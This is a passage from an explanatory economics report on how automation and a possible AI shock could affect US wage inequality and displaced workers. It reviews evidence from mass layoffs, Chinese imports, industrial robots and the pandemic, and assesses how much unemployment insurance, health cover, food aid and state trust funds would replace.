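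Pay at the bottom rose for a different reason. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that low-wage workers' pay grew fastest after 2020 because employers were short of staff and workers could easily switch to a better-paying firm. This undid roughly a third of the growth since 1980 in the pay gap between high-paid and low-paid workers. By 2025, however, pay was again growing more slowly at the bottom than at the top, according to the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker.

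The wage compression is good evidence that machines were not pushing down demand for low-paid work in those years. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because language models mainly take over office tasks. If they displaced people, they would hold back graduates' pay and could make wages more equal, narrowing the gap between cleaners and accountants, even as the owners of capital pulled further ahead.

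### How much did automation widen pay gaps before AI?

The most direct evidence that automation has increased inequality concerns wages and predates chatbots. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and place of birth, and examined why pay rose so much faster in some groups than in others between 1980 and 2016.

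They could not observe how much work each group had lost to machines, so they constructed a measure from where people worked. For each industry, they multiplied three numbers and then added up the results:

*share of the group's pay earned in the industry × how much more likely the group is than average to do routine jobs there × fall in the industry's labour share due to automation*

Suppose a group earns half its pay in car factories, is twice as likely as the average worker there to do a routine job, and automation cuts the industry's labour share by 20%. The group's displacement from car-making is 0.5 × 2 × 20%, or 20%. An equally educated group working in hospitals would have a displacement close to zero.

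Groups with high scores fell far behind, which accounted for between 50% and 70% of the changes in pay differences between groups. The relationship held up when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for market power and the decline of unions. Their *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024) puts the figure at 52%. About a fifth of that came from firms automating jobs that paid above the going rate, so the people who lost those jobs also lost the premium.

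These estimates compare groups of workers, so they leave out any effect common to all groups and cannot establish whether automation lowered the average wage. The 2022 estimate also excludes inequality among similar workers, such as two graduates of the same age. Neither paper covers income from capital, so the percentage cannot be applied to the wealth of the top 1%. The nearest thing to an estimate for top incomes is the 75% figure from Moll and colleagues, which is an upper bound at best.

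The fall in each industry's labour share is the weakest component. Acemoglu and Restrepo tie it to the spread of robots, specialised machinery and software, which is better than attributing every fall to automation. But an industry could install robots and lose its unions in the same decade, and it would be hard to separate the two effects in the data.

### Other causes

**Unions.** Western and Rosenfeld (2011), in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attribute between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality from 1973 to 2007 to the decline of unions. The threat of automation can weaken unions, and weak unions are less able to resist automation, so this share partly overlaps with the one for automation and the two should not be added together.

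**Dominant firms.** Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that the US labour share fell mainly because sales moved to large, very profitable firms that spend a small part of their revenue on pay. The typical firm's labour share changed little. This is evidence against the idea that every employer was replacing people with machines, but automation could still be a cause if a few large firms automated first and took customers from the rest.

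Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that the labour share fell most in industries where import competition increased most. Their preferred explanation is that firms moved the labour-intensive parts of production abroad. To an American worker this feels much like automation, because the work goes elsewhere and the owners keep the saving.

Hope and Limberg (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of Major Tax Cuts for the Rich*, studied 18 rich countries over fifty years. A major tax cut for the rich raised the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income by a little under one percentage point. Lower taxes also leave the rich with more to save, which raises their share of wealth even if the labour market does not change.

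A comparison with Europe suggests that causes like these matter a lot. The *World Inequality Report 2018* estimates that the top 1% received about 10% of income in the United States and western Europe in 1980. By 2016 their share had risen to 20% in the United States but only 12% in western Europe. Firms on both continents could buy the same computers and robots, and German factories used more robots per worker than American ones. Technology may have made the American rise possible, but it cannot explain on its own why the rise was so much smaller in western Europe.

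The timing also suggests that AI did not cause most of the widening. The top 1%'s share of US wealth rose from roughly 23% in 1989 to 32.5%, and most of that increase came before ChatGPT. The share levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and three years of strong share prices drove the latest rise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

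### Disputes over the measurements

Economists disagree about how much inequality has grown and why. The best-known dispute is over the top 1%'s share of income. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that this share, before tax, has roughly doubled since 1980, to nearly 20%. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who also start from tax returns, put it at about 14% in 2019. After taxes and transfers, they find that it has hardly changed since the early 1960s.

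The two sets of estimates differ because of income that does not appear on tax returns, which is a large part of the national total. Piketty, Saez and Zucman allocate unreported business income largely in proportion to what people report, so most of it goes to the top. Auten and Splinter rely more on audits, in which many people who reported modest incomes are found to have hidden large ones. They also correct for the 1986 tax reform, which led many business owners to report profits on their personal returns instead of through a company. Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that Auten and Splinter spread untaxed income implausibly evenly.

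Both sides find that the top share of income before tax rose. If Auten and Splinter are right, taxes and transfers absorbed nearly all of that rise, which would be an encouraging sign that the same system could absorb a larger increase.

*Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality*, by Catherine, Miller and Sarin, adds the value of promised state pensions to household wealth and finds that the share held by the richest households has barely changed in three decades. Pension rights are worth a lot to people who would otherwise have to save for old age. But they offer little protection against displacement, because a 45-year-old who loses a job cannot sell them to pay the rent.

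The self-employed are the main difficulty in measuring the labour share. A café owner's earnings are partly pay for her work and partly a return on her premises and equipment, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin calculate that this method produced about a third of the decline they studied in the official labour share.

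Depreciation, the loss in value of equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete, also affects labour's measured share of output. Suppose output is 100, wages are 60 and firms spend 10 replacing worn-out equipment. Labour receives 60% of gross output but 67% of net output, the 90 left for people to spend or save. If depreciation rises to 15, the gross share stays at 60% and the net share rises to 71%. The difference between the two shares will matter more as firms spend heavily on AI chips, which lose value quickly. Money spent replacing the chips counts towards capital's gross share but does not make their owners richer.

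Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that the long-run rise in capital's share of income after depreciation came from housing, which benefited homeowners and landlords and has little to do with machines replacing workers. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, attribute the whole fall in the gross labour share to an accounting change in which statisticians began to treat spending on software and research as investment. Their result depends on counting all the income from those assets as capital income, although some of it pays the people who created them.

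### What pattern would point to automation?

A single national ratio cannot show why the gap between rich and poor is widening, because several causes move the ratio in the same direction. Their effects differ in more detailed data.

| Cause | Where the labour share falls | Whose pay falls behind | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Inside the firms that adopt the technology | People who did the automated tasks, compared with equally educated people who did not | Rises in those firms |
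| Dominant firms | In the national total, as sales move to firms with high profit margins | No particular occupation | May not change, while margins rise |
| Weaker unions | Where unions used to be strong | Former union members, whatever their tasks | Little change |
| Imports | In industries with foreign competitors | Workers in those industries | May rise, but domestic production falls |
| Higher share prices | Nowhere | Nobody | No change |

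Researchers have found little of this pattern for AI. Pay did not fall to match the shortfall in young people's employment, and the shortfall was not clearly linked to the firms that use AI. Much stronger evidence would require payroll records linked to records of which firms use AI and for what. If pay and hiring fell for exposed workers in those firms but not in similar firms without AI, while sales held up and output per worker rose, none of the other causes in the table could easily explain it.

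## What happened to workers and places in past shocks?

AI has not yet cost many people their jobs, so the best evidence on how workers, towns and benefit systems would cope comes from other causes of job loss. Studies of mass layoffs measure how losing a job affects a worker's earnings over many years. Chinese imports and industrial robots cut labour demand in whole areas at once, and the 2020 pandemic tested how fast a government could replace lost wages.

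### Mass layoffs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, combined the earnings histories of workers in Pennsylvania with records of the firms that employed them. They compared long-serving workers who left distressed firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. In the long term, those who left earned an average of 25% less per year. Their earnings began to fall before they left, presumably because struggling firms cut hours first. Losses varied little by age and sex, but more with the state of the local labour market and the worker's old industry.

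In the working paper that came before the article, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) reported large losses even for displaced workers who moved to similar firms. Obsolete skills would not explain those losses, because the workers' skills should still have been useful there. They concluded that workers had lost "some unidentified attribute of the employment relationship". It could be seniority pay, knowledge useful in only one firm, or a job that paid above the going rate.

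Losses in Pennsylvania may have been unusually large. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, which uses similar records from Connecticut, workers' earnings losses were more than 30% at first but no more than 15% six years later. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who drew unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had an unusually high proportion of them. People who find another job immediately lose much less than people who have to search.

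Men laid off when unemployment was high lost more earnings than those laid off when it was low. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's earnings losses over the twenty years after a mass layoff, discounting later years at 5%. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Spread evenly over the twenty years, these losses are equivalent to pay cuts of about 11% and 22%.

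Unemployment insurance covers little of this kind of loss. Half pay for 26 weeks, a common limit in the United States, replaces a quarter of a year's earnings, and it stops when the worker takes a new job. Most of the loss comes after that, through lower pay. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who take a lower-paid job, is meant to reduce that later loss.

An AI shock would probably do similar harm to experienced office staff, because their pay also reflects seniority and knowledge of one employer. The unemployment rate could be a poor guide to the size of their losses, though. Davis and von Wachter used it to measure how hard it was to find another job, but in late 2026 few US firms were hiring even though unemployment was only 4.0%. A bookkeeper who lost a job in that market might suffer a loss closer to those seen in recessions.

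Two differences limit the comparison. Firms that replace staff with AI may be profitable, unlike the distressed firms in Pennsylvania, so they could afford severance pay or find people other work. The recession study, NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, looked at men under 50 who had at least three years in the job. Neither study covers people at the start of their careers, the only group whose employment has fallen behind in AI-exposed occupations so far.

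### Chinese imports

Chinese imports hit many firms in the same town at once, because firms in a town tended to make similar goods. A layoff at one firm, by contrast, can leave the rest of the local economy intact. Between 1991 and 2007, Chinese goods rose from 0.6% to 4.6% of US spending on goods, and the share of working-age Americans with a factory job fell by a third.

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied the effects of rising Chinese imports on 722 US commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They divided the growth in each industry's Chinese imports among the zones according to where its workers were. A zone that made toys or furniture therefore counted as heavily exposed, while one with just as many factory jobs in other industries might not. Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, so they used China's sales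 to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth due to changes in China.

An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age adults with a job by 0.77 percentage points. Only about a quarter of that fall appeared as unemployment. The rest came from people leaving the labour force, which the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expect from rapid progress in AI. The share with a job fell by 1.11 points among people without any college education and by 0.42 among everyone else. Few people moved away. Pay held up in manufacturing, perhaps because the most productive workers kept their jobs, but it fell by about 0.8% in other sectors, as displaced workers looked for jobs in local services and households had less to spend on them.

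The safety net replaced only a small part of the lost income. For each $1,000 of import exposure, wage income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by $58 per resident. Because residents include children and pensioners, that increase comes to roughly $80 per working-age adult, or about 15% of the lost earnings. A good part of the increase was medical care rather than cash.

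| Programme | Extra spending per resident | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare (for older and disabled people) and Medicaid (for poorer people) | $18.27 | 32% |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 | 17% |
| Social Security disability insurance | $8.40 | 15% |
| Means-tested income support, including food aid | $7.20 | 12% |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 | 6% |
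| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 | 6% |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | 0.4% |
| Other transfers | $6.50 | 11% |

The estimates for medical care and unemployment benefits are too imprecise to distinguish clearly from zero. Even so, the two programmes meant for people who lose their jobs rank near the bottom. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created for workers displaced by imports, grew by a large percentage, but from almost nothing. Disability insurance grew by more than thirty times as many dollars. About one in ten of the people who lost work went on to draw disability insurance, which requires them to be too disabled to work, and most recipients stay on it until they retire or die.

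*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) follows the same areas for nearly a decade after the shock peaked around 2010, when China's share of the US market stopped rising. In 2019, the more exposed areas still had lower employment rates and lower income per person. Imports had reduced the share of adults working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, and 86% of that loss appeared as a fall in the overall employment rate. Transfers were still higher, mainly through Social Security and Medicare, but means-tested aid for poor households hardly responded over this longer period, even though incomes had fallen.

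Recessions leave a similar pattern. Hershbein and Stuart (2022) found that transfers offset an average of 16% of the earnings lost in harder-hit areas. Unemployment insurance provided most of this support at first, and medical, retirement and disability benefits took over later. The 16% is close to the 15% for imports, which suggests that the American system normally replaces about one-sixth of lost earnings in a depressed area without new laws, although the two calculations differ in method.

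**Areas exposed to Chinese imports regained their lost jobs, but the new jobs mostly went to different workers.** *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses linked records of individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to show who got the new jobs. After 2010 the exposed areas regained more jobs than they had lost. Most of the new jobs went to people who had been too young to work when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and to immigrants taking their first American job. Many were in low-paying services such as shops, hotels, schools and health care. Workers who had been in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely to have left work or taken lower-paid jobs, and less likely to have found work in another area.

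This fits with the lower employment rates in the 2021 study because the population of exposed areas held up better than elsewhere. The number of jobs rose, but the number of adults without one rose even more. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the safety net helped to create the new jobs, as former factory workers grew old in the same places and their pensions and Medicare paid for nurses and carers. If so, the transfers helped these places more than their effect on household income indicates.

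Economists dispute the size of the shock more than its direction. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, cites a re-estimate by Jonathan Rothwell, who analysed the two periods separately and found the effect 21% smaller for the main years of the shock and 63% smaller for the years before it. Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the overall decline in US manufacturing Chinese imports could explain, but accepted that this does not weaken the case that some communities were hurt for a long time. Autor and colleagues themselves attribute about a quarter of the decline from 2000 to 2007 to the supply-driven rise in Chinese imports. Their method compares areas, so it cannot capture gains that all areas shared, such as cheaper goods. Even with generous estimates of those gains, they calculate that a substantial number of areas ended up poorer.

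Like Chinese imports, AI offers a cheap substitute for a particular kind of work, and the damage could spread to local shops and services in the same way. Autor and colleagues attribute most of the long-run fall in manufacturing jobs to young men who never entered the industry, and payroll records for AI-exposed occupations also point to fewer hires.

The areas that coped best with import competition had many graduates. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of areas most exposed to it. In 2000, 43% of working-age people in North Hickory had a factory job and 16% had a degree. In Raleigh-Cary the figures were 17% and 34%. Areas with many graduates, like Raleigh-Cary, eventually gained enough other jobs to replace the lost factory jobs, and some residents moved away. In areas with few graduates, job losses spread beyond manufacturing and residents stayed.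 An AI shock would probably hit places like Raleigh first. That is encouraging if graduates did well because they are mobile and adaptable, but much less so if they did well because office work was growing, since AI would now be taking over that work.

### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer parallel in one respect, because firms bought them to do tasks that their own workers had done. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied machines that run without an operator and can be reprogrammed for tasks such as welding, painting and packing. As in the import studies, they estimated each commuting zone's exposure from its mix of industries. They used the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them to separate technical progress from American conditions.

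The number of robots in the US rose by about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In an area with that increase, the share of people in work ended up 0.39 percentage points lower, and wages 0.77% lower, than in an area with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services that depended on factory wages. The national loss is smaller, about 3.3 jobs per robot, because other areas gained from cheaper goods and from profits on the machines. The national estimate is less certain because it relies on a model of trade between areas as well as on local comparisons.

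Robots had a different effect in Germany. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) found in *German Robots* that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs made up for all of them. Existing factory workers in industries with more robots were no more likely to lose their jobs, and were more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a different role. Factories cut jobs by hiring fewer young people.

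Dauth and colleagues report that incumbent workers accepted lower wages in exchange for that security. Machine operators with mid-level skills lost the most, while highly qualified managers gained. Robots raised output per worker but not average pay, so labour's share of income fell. German workers avoided the layoffs that cost Pennsylvanian workers a quarter of their earnings, but factory owners kept the productivity gain.

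Institutions probably explain part of the difference between the two countries. In their slides on *Adjusting to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) point to retraining within firms and to laws that make dismissal expensive. In a 2021 article on Oxford University Press's blog, they describe workers who used to bolt cars together moving into maintenance, software or marketing at the same company. Firms moved workers in this way more often in regions with more union members, and the researchers think unions accepted modest wage rises in return.

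Germany differs from the United States in many other ways, so comparing the two countries cannot settle the matter. For example, Germany expanded its exports to China while the United States did not, so its factories had more work to offer. Better evidence comes from comparing plants within Germany. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, examined works councils, the elected bodies that represent a plant's employees to management. Where a plant had a council, existing workers were less likely to leave when robots arrived, and the plant trained more people. Older workers benefited most. Plants with councils did not adopt fewer robots, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The councils made less difference when workers were scarce, because firms then had their own reasons to keep people. Plants with councils may differ from others in other ways,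 so the councils may not account for all of these results.

German institutions shifted the burden of automation from people in their fifties, who would have struggled to find new work, to people who had not yet been hired. Young people can look elsewhere more easily, and German services were growing. With AI, the same arrangement would protect a bank's existing clerks and leave graduates to find another way to start their careers. It also depends on the firm having other work for people to move to. Language models can now do much of the work in software and marketing, two of the fields the former car workers moved into.

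### The pandemic of 2020-21

Imports and robots took jobs more slowly than in the ten-year loss described at the start. If robots lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points nationally, they eliminated about 390,000 jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute the loss of about 980,000 factory jobs from 2000 to 2007 to growth in Chinese supply.

| Shock | Jobs lost | Average per month |
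|---|---|---|
| US robots, 1993-2007 | 0.4 million | 2,300 |
| Chinese imports, 2000-2007 | 1 million | 12,000 |
| Hypothetical loss of 5% of jobs over ten years | 8 million | 67,000 |
| Pandemic, March and April 2020 | 22 million | 11 million |

The safety net did not replace most of the income workers lost in shocks far slower than those Amodei and others fear. The pandemic is the only recent shock that was faster, and during it the government paid most recipients more than they had lost.

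In late March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July. It also made benefits last longer and opened a new programme for self-employed and gig workers, whom ordinary insurance leaves out. A flat sum was crude, but many states' computer systems could not have calculated a different supplement for each worker. Legislators chose $600 because it would raise the average claimant's benefit to roughly the average wage.

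Most claimants had earned less than average. If a state paid half of previous earnings, a worker who had earned $500 a week received $250 plus the $600 supplement, or 170% of the old wage. Under that formula, anyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week received more than they had earned. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, applied each state's rules to earnings data and found that 76% of eligible workers could receive more than they had lost and that the median replacement rate was 145%.

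Poverty in the United States fell in 2020, during the worst collapse in employment since the 1930s. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts taxes and benefits, went from about 12% of Americans in 2019 to about 9% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2021. The Bureau estimated that cheques sent to most households kept 11.7 million people out of poverty in 2020, compared with 5.5 million for unemployment insurance. Most of the aid then expired, and the rate returned to 12.4% in 2022.

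Household spending followed the payments closely. Farrell, Ganong and colleagues (2020) found that unemployed JPMorgan Chase customers spent about 10% more after benefits arrived than before they lost their jobs, while those who waited a long time for the money cut their spending by about 20%. Later research by Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024) found that the generous benefits had only small effects on how quickly people took jobs. Vacancies were scarce in 2020 and many claimants were waiting for their employer to reopen, so the effect could be larger in an ordinary labour market.

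About half the states ended the extra pandemic unemployment benefits early in the summer of 2021, partly to push people back to work. Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, compared claimants in 22 of these states with claimants elsewhere. Two months later, employment was 4.4 percentage points higher among those cut off. On average, they had lost $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings. Employers were hiring fast then. After a lasting fall in labour demand, vacancies would be scarcer, so claimants would probably replace even less of their lost benefits.

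The programme was harder to run than to fund. Claims overwhelmed state offices, and many people waited weeks or months for a first payment. The new programme for the self-employed at first let applicants report their own past earnings without proof, which sped up payments but also attracted organised fraud. The US Government Accountability Office (2023) estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. Tighter checks reduced fraud but delayed honest claims. A government that expected an AI shock could avoid much of this delay and fraud by linking its benefit offices to payroll and tax records beforehand.

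Congress also tied the payments to fixed dates rather than to the state of the labour market. The $600 supplement stopped at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%. A $300 supplement began in January 2021. The remaining federal programmes ended on 6 September 2021, leaving more than seven million people with no unemployment benefit.

European governments mostly paid employers to keep workers on. Under short-time work, a firm cuts its employees' hours, and the state replaces part of the lost pay while they remain on the payroll. Germany normally replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, and raised the rate during the pandemic for people who spent a long time on the scheme. About six million Germans were on it in April 2020. German unemployment rose by only about one percentage point, while the US rate rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April. Part of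 that gap comes from how workers were counted, since a German waiter at home on short-time pay counted as employed, while an American waiter on temporary layoff counted as unemployed.

Short-time work preserved the tie between worker and employer, which the Pennsylvania workers in Jacobson and colleagues' study seem to have lost for good. It suited a pandemic because restaurants and factories were going to need the same people again. In the United States, too, a large majority of people unemployed in April 2020 described their layoff as temporary, and most who lost work that month expected to return to their old employer. Voters and legislators could treat the cost, about $900 billion in US unemployment benefits alone, as a one-time expense.

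An AI shock would require payments just as fast, with the same reach to people whom ordinary insurance misses, but it would have no end date. Paying a firm to keep clerks whose work a program now does would delay their move to other jobs, unless the firm used the time to retrain them. For permanent job losses, Germany has a separate version of this support that pays workers for up to a year, usually through a company set up to retrain them and find them new jobs.

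## How much of the lost income would today's benefits replace?

The United States has no large scheme like Germany's for workers whose jobs have gone for good. The closest thing, Trade Adjustment Assistance, has admitted no new groups of workers since July 2022. Americans displaced by AI would therefore depend on ordinary unemployment insurance. It replaces less than 40% of the old wage on average, usually for 26 weeks at most, and in early 2026 about one in four unemployed people were receiving it. Each state sets its own benefits and time limits, and most of the taxes that pay for them, so workers who lose the same job in different states could receive very different help.

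### Who receives anything?

To qualify for unemployment insurance, people must have lost a job through no fault of their own, be available for work and be looking for it, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's (2026) report on its own programme. They also need enough recent earnings or hours of work. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) lists thresholds such as $1,300 in one quarter in California and 680 hours in Washington state. Most people who lost a steady office job would pass either test.

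Employers' payroll taxes fund US unemployment insurance, so it generally leaves out freelancers and the self-employed. There were about 16.5 million of these workers in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. People looking for a first job can rarely claim it either, and about 1.2 million Americans completed a bachelor's degree in 2024.

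Almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for unemployment insurance, according to a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding cited in Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Confusing rules and a complicated application discourage people from applying.

In February 2026, 1.85 million people were drawing state unemployment benefits and 7.57 million were unemployed, a recipiency rate of 24%, according to the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2026), which campaigns for workers. A displaced employee's chances of receiving benefits are better, because the unemployed also include people who resigned, people new to the labour market and people whose benefits have run out. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Benefit Adequacy and Recipiency Report* (2023) found that the rate varied widely by state in 2022, from below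 15% in 12 states to above 30% in 10.

The slow labour market of 2025 was a small test of how states respond. In Virginia, where the federal government laid off many workers, the number of people claiming unemployment benefits rose by 27%. In Florida, the number fell by 12.8% even though unemployment rose from 3.4% to 4.3%. NELP treats such falls as a failure of the state systems. Florida's fall may be partly because the state pays benefits for only 12 weeks, so more people run out of benefits before finding work when the job market slows. If so, claims data would be misleading when governments most need them.

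### How much, and for how long?

The average replacement rate of under 40% comes from Perez (2025), *Unemployment insurance*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Replacement Rates Report* describes two official versions of the rate. The first averages each claimant's benefit as a share of their wage, and the second divides the average benefit by the average wage. In Tennessee in 2019, the first method gave 37% and the second 32%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI replacement rates* (2021). The gap is mostly due to weekly caps on benefits, which mean that high earners raise the average wage a lot but the average benefit very little.

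Most states aim to pay about half of previous earnings up to a weekly cap, which in 2026 ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington. The next table applies five states' rules to two people without children, a clerk who earned $900 a week (about $47,000 a year) and a programmer who earned $2,500 a week (about $130,000 a year). It also shows the total payout as a share of a year's pay for someone still out of work after twelve months.

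| State | Cap and time limit | Clerk: share of weekly pay | Clerk: share of a year's pay | Programmer: share of weekly pay | Programmer: share of a year's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | $235, 26 weeks | 26% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Florida | $275, 12 weeks | 31% | 7% | 11% | 3% |
| California | $450, 26 weeks | 50% | 25% | 18% | 9% |
| New York | $869, 26 weeks | 50% | 25% | 35% | 17% |
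| Washington | $1,152, 26 weeks | 50% | 25% | 46% | 23% |

State caps on weekly benefits average $566, according to the Wisconsin department, so in a typical state anyone earning more than about $59,000 a year gets back less than half their pay. The average replacement rate depends on who is claiming, so it would fall if AI displaced programmers, analysts and accountants, even if no state changed its rules. Many of them work in California, which is among the states whose caps would cost them most. High earners usually have more savings, but many also have mortgages based on their salaries.

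An old standard for adequate benefits is half of the previous wage for six months, with a cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The National Academy of Social Insurance (2020) traces this standard, which never became federal law, to the early years of the programme. The Academy's 2023 report found that only one state and one other jurisdiction had caps above the recommended level.

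Until 2009 every state offered at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, but 13 have since cut that, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unemployment Insurance System Unprepared for Another Recession*. Arkansas now stops at 12 weeks and Iowa at 16, while Florida's limit lengthens when the state's unemployment rate rises. Even in the calm year to July 2026, when the average claim lasted about 16 weeks, 36% of claimants used up their entitlement, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. In April 2026, 27.4% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to official figures cited in Multi-Housing News' *2026 Employment Update*.

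A federal-state programme called Extended Benefits is supposed to add 13 or 20 weeks of benefits when unemployment is high, but it has three weaknesses in a rapid fall in labour demand.

- It starts late. It relies on a thirteen-week average, so people can run out of benefits before it switches on, as the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis* (2025) points out.
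- Its basic trigger counts claimants and ignores everyone else without a job. At least 5% of a state's insured workers must be claiming, when the national figure in 2026 was about 1.3%. Suppose 8 million jobs disappeared in a year and 5.2 million people were out of work at the end, as in the slower of the one-year cases worked earlier. Even if all of them claimed, the national rate would reach only about 4.5%. Some states also use a trigger based on total unemployment, which such a shock would probably set off, but Perez counts only 27 states and territories that had adopted it by 2023.
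- It looks for a rise. The rate must be well above its level in the previous two years, so if unemployment went up and stayed up, the programme would in time switch itself off.

Congress has temporarily extended benefits nine times, by Equitable Growth's count. Each extension needed a new law and a sense of emergency, which a slow loss of office jobs might not create.

### Health cover and food aid

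Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, their own or a relative's, so losing a job can mean losing cover too. A federal law known as COBRA generally lets people who lose a job keep the employer's plan for 18 months if they pay the whole premium plus a 2% fee. The health policy organisation KFF put the average premium for family cover at $26,993 in 2025. Under COBRA, that would cost about $2,290 a month, which is more than the average unemployment benefit of about $2,130 a month.

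Other routes to health coverage have narrowed. The increase in subsidies for people who buy their own insurance expired at the end of 2025. Medicaid covers most low-income adults in 40 states, but a single person qualifies only with an income of up to about $1,800 a month. Someone receiving the average unemployment benefit is over that limit until the benefit runs out. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 requires most adults covered this way to show 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering. States must apply the rule from January 2027 unless they obtain a delay.

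The same law tightened food stamps (SNAP), which pay a single person at most about $300 a month. Adults without young children can receive them for only three months in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month, and looking for a job does not count on its own. Congress raised the upper age for this limit from 54 to 64 and extended it to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. States could previously suspend the limit in areas that were short of jobs, but in nearly all of the country they can now do so only where unemployment is above 10%, a level the national rate has exceeded only twice since the Second World War. A 58-year-old bookkeeper laid off in a city with 8% unemployment would get three months of food stamps unless she found work or training.

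Food aid provided only modest help even before these changes, because its benefits are small and its eligibility rules strict. EconoFact's *Job Loss and the Safety Net* made the same point during the pandemic and added that ordinary unemployment insurance helps better-off households most. A displaced office worker would therefore get food and medical aid only after savings and unemployment insurance had run out. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey, cited by Equitable Growth, 37% of respondents said they could not cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

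### Where the money comes from

Employers pay a state tax on each worker's wages up to a limit, the taxable wage base, and the state puts the money into its own trust fund at the US Treasury. The federal minimum for the base is $7,000 a year, which California and Florida use. The median state used $14,000 in 2025, while Washington taxes the first $78,200. With a $7,000 base, an employer pays the same tax for a well-paid programmer as for a part-time cleaner. California's top rate of 6.2% brings in $434 per worker per year, so it would take 27 years of tax at that rate to cover one worker who draws the maximum benefit for 26 weeks.

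States are supposed to save in good years for the next recession. The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report* (2026) tests whether they have saved enough by comparing two ratios:

*solvency = (trust fund ÷ a year's wages) ÷ (average benefits ÷ wages in the three costliest of the past 20 years)*

A score of 1 means that the fund could pay for one year of benefits at a typical recession level without new tax revenue. Colorado's fund held 0.55% of a year's wages, and benefits in its three worst years averaged 1.36%, so it scored 0.40, enough for about five months.

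At the start of 2026, only 18 states scored 1 or more, compared with 31 just before the pandemic. State funds held $75.3 billion in total. California's fund was practically empty and owed the federal government $21.4 billion. It last met the standard in 1990. CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026) reports that the state expects this debt to grow further by the end of 2026, after six years of mostly low unemployment.

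The standard is also modest for this purpose. It is based on past recessions, which were temporary, and requires a fund to cover one year of spending at recession levels. A state could score 1 and still have nothing left in the second year of a lasting fall in labour demand.

### A stress test

In the year to July 2026, the average payment was $492 a week, or about $12,800 per claimant over 26 weeks. The table multiplies this by the number of extra claimants and compares the total with the reserves. It assumes that ordinary taxes keep covering ordinary claims, as they roughly do now.

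| Extra claimants | Cost of 26 weeks | Share of all state reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $26 billion | 34% |
| 4 million | $51 billion | 68% |
| 6 million | $77 billion | 102% |
| 8 million | $102 billion | 136% |

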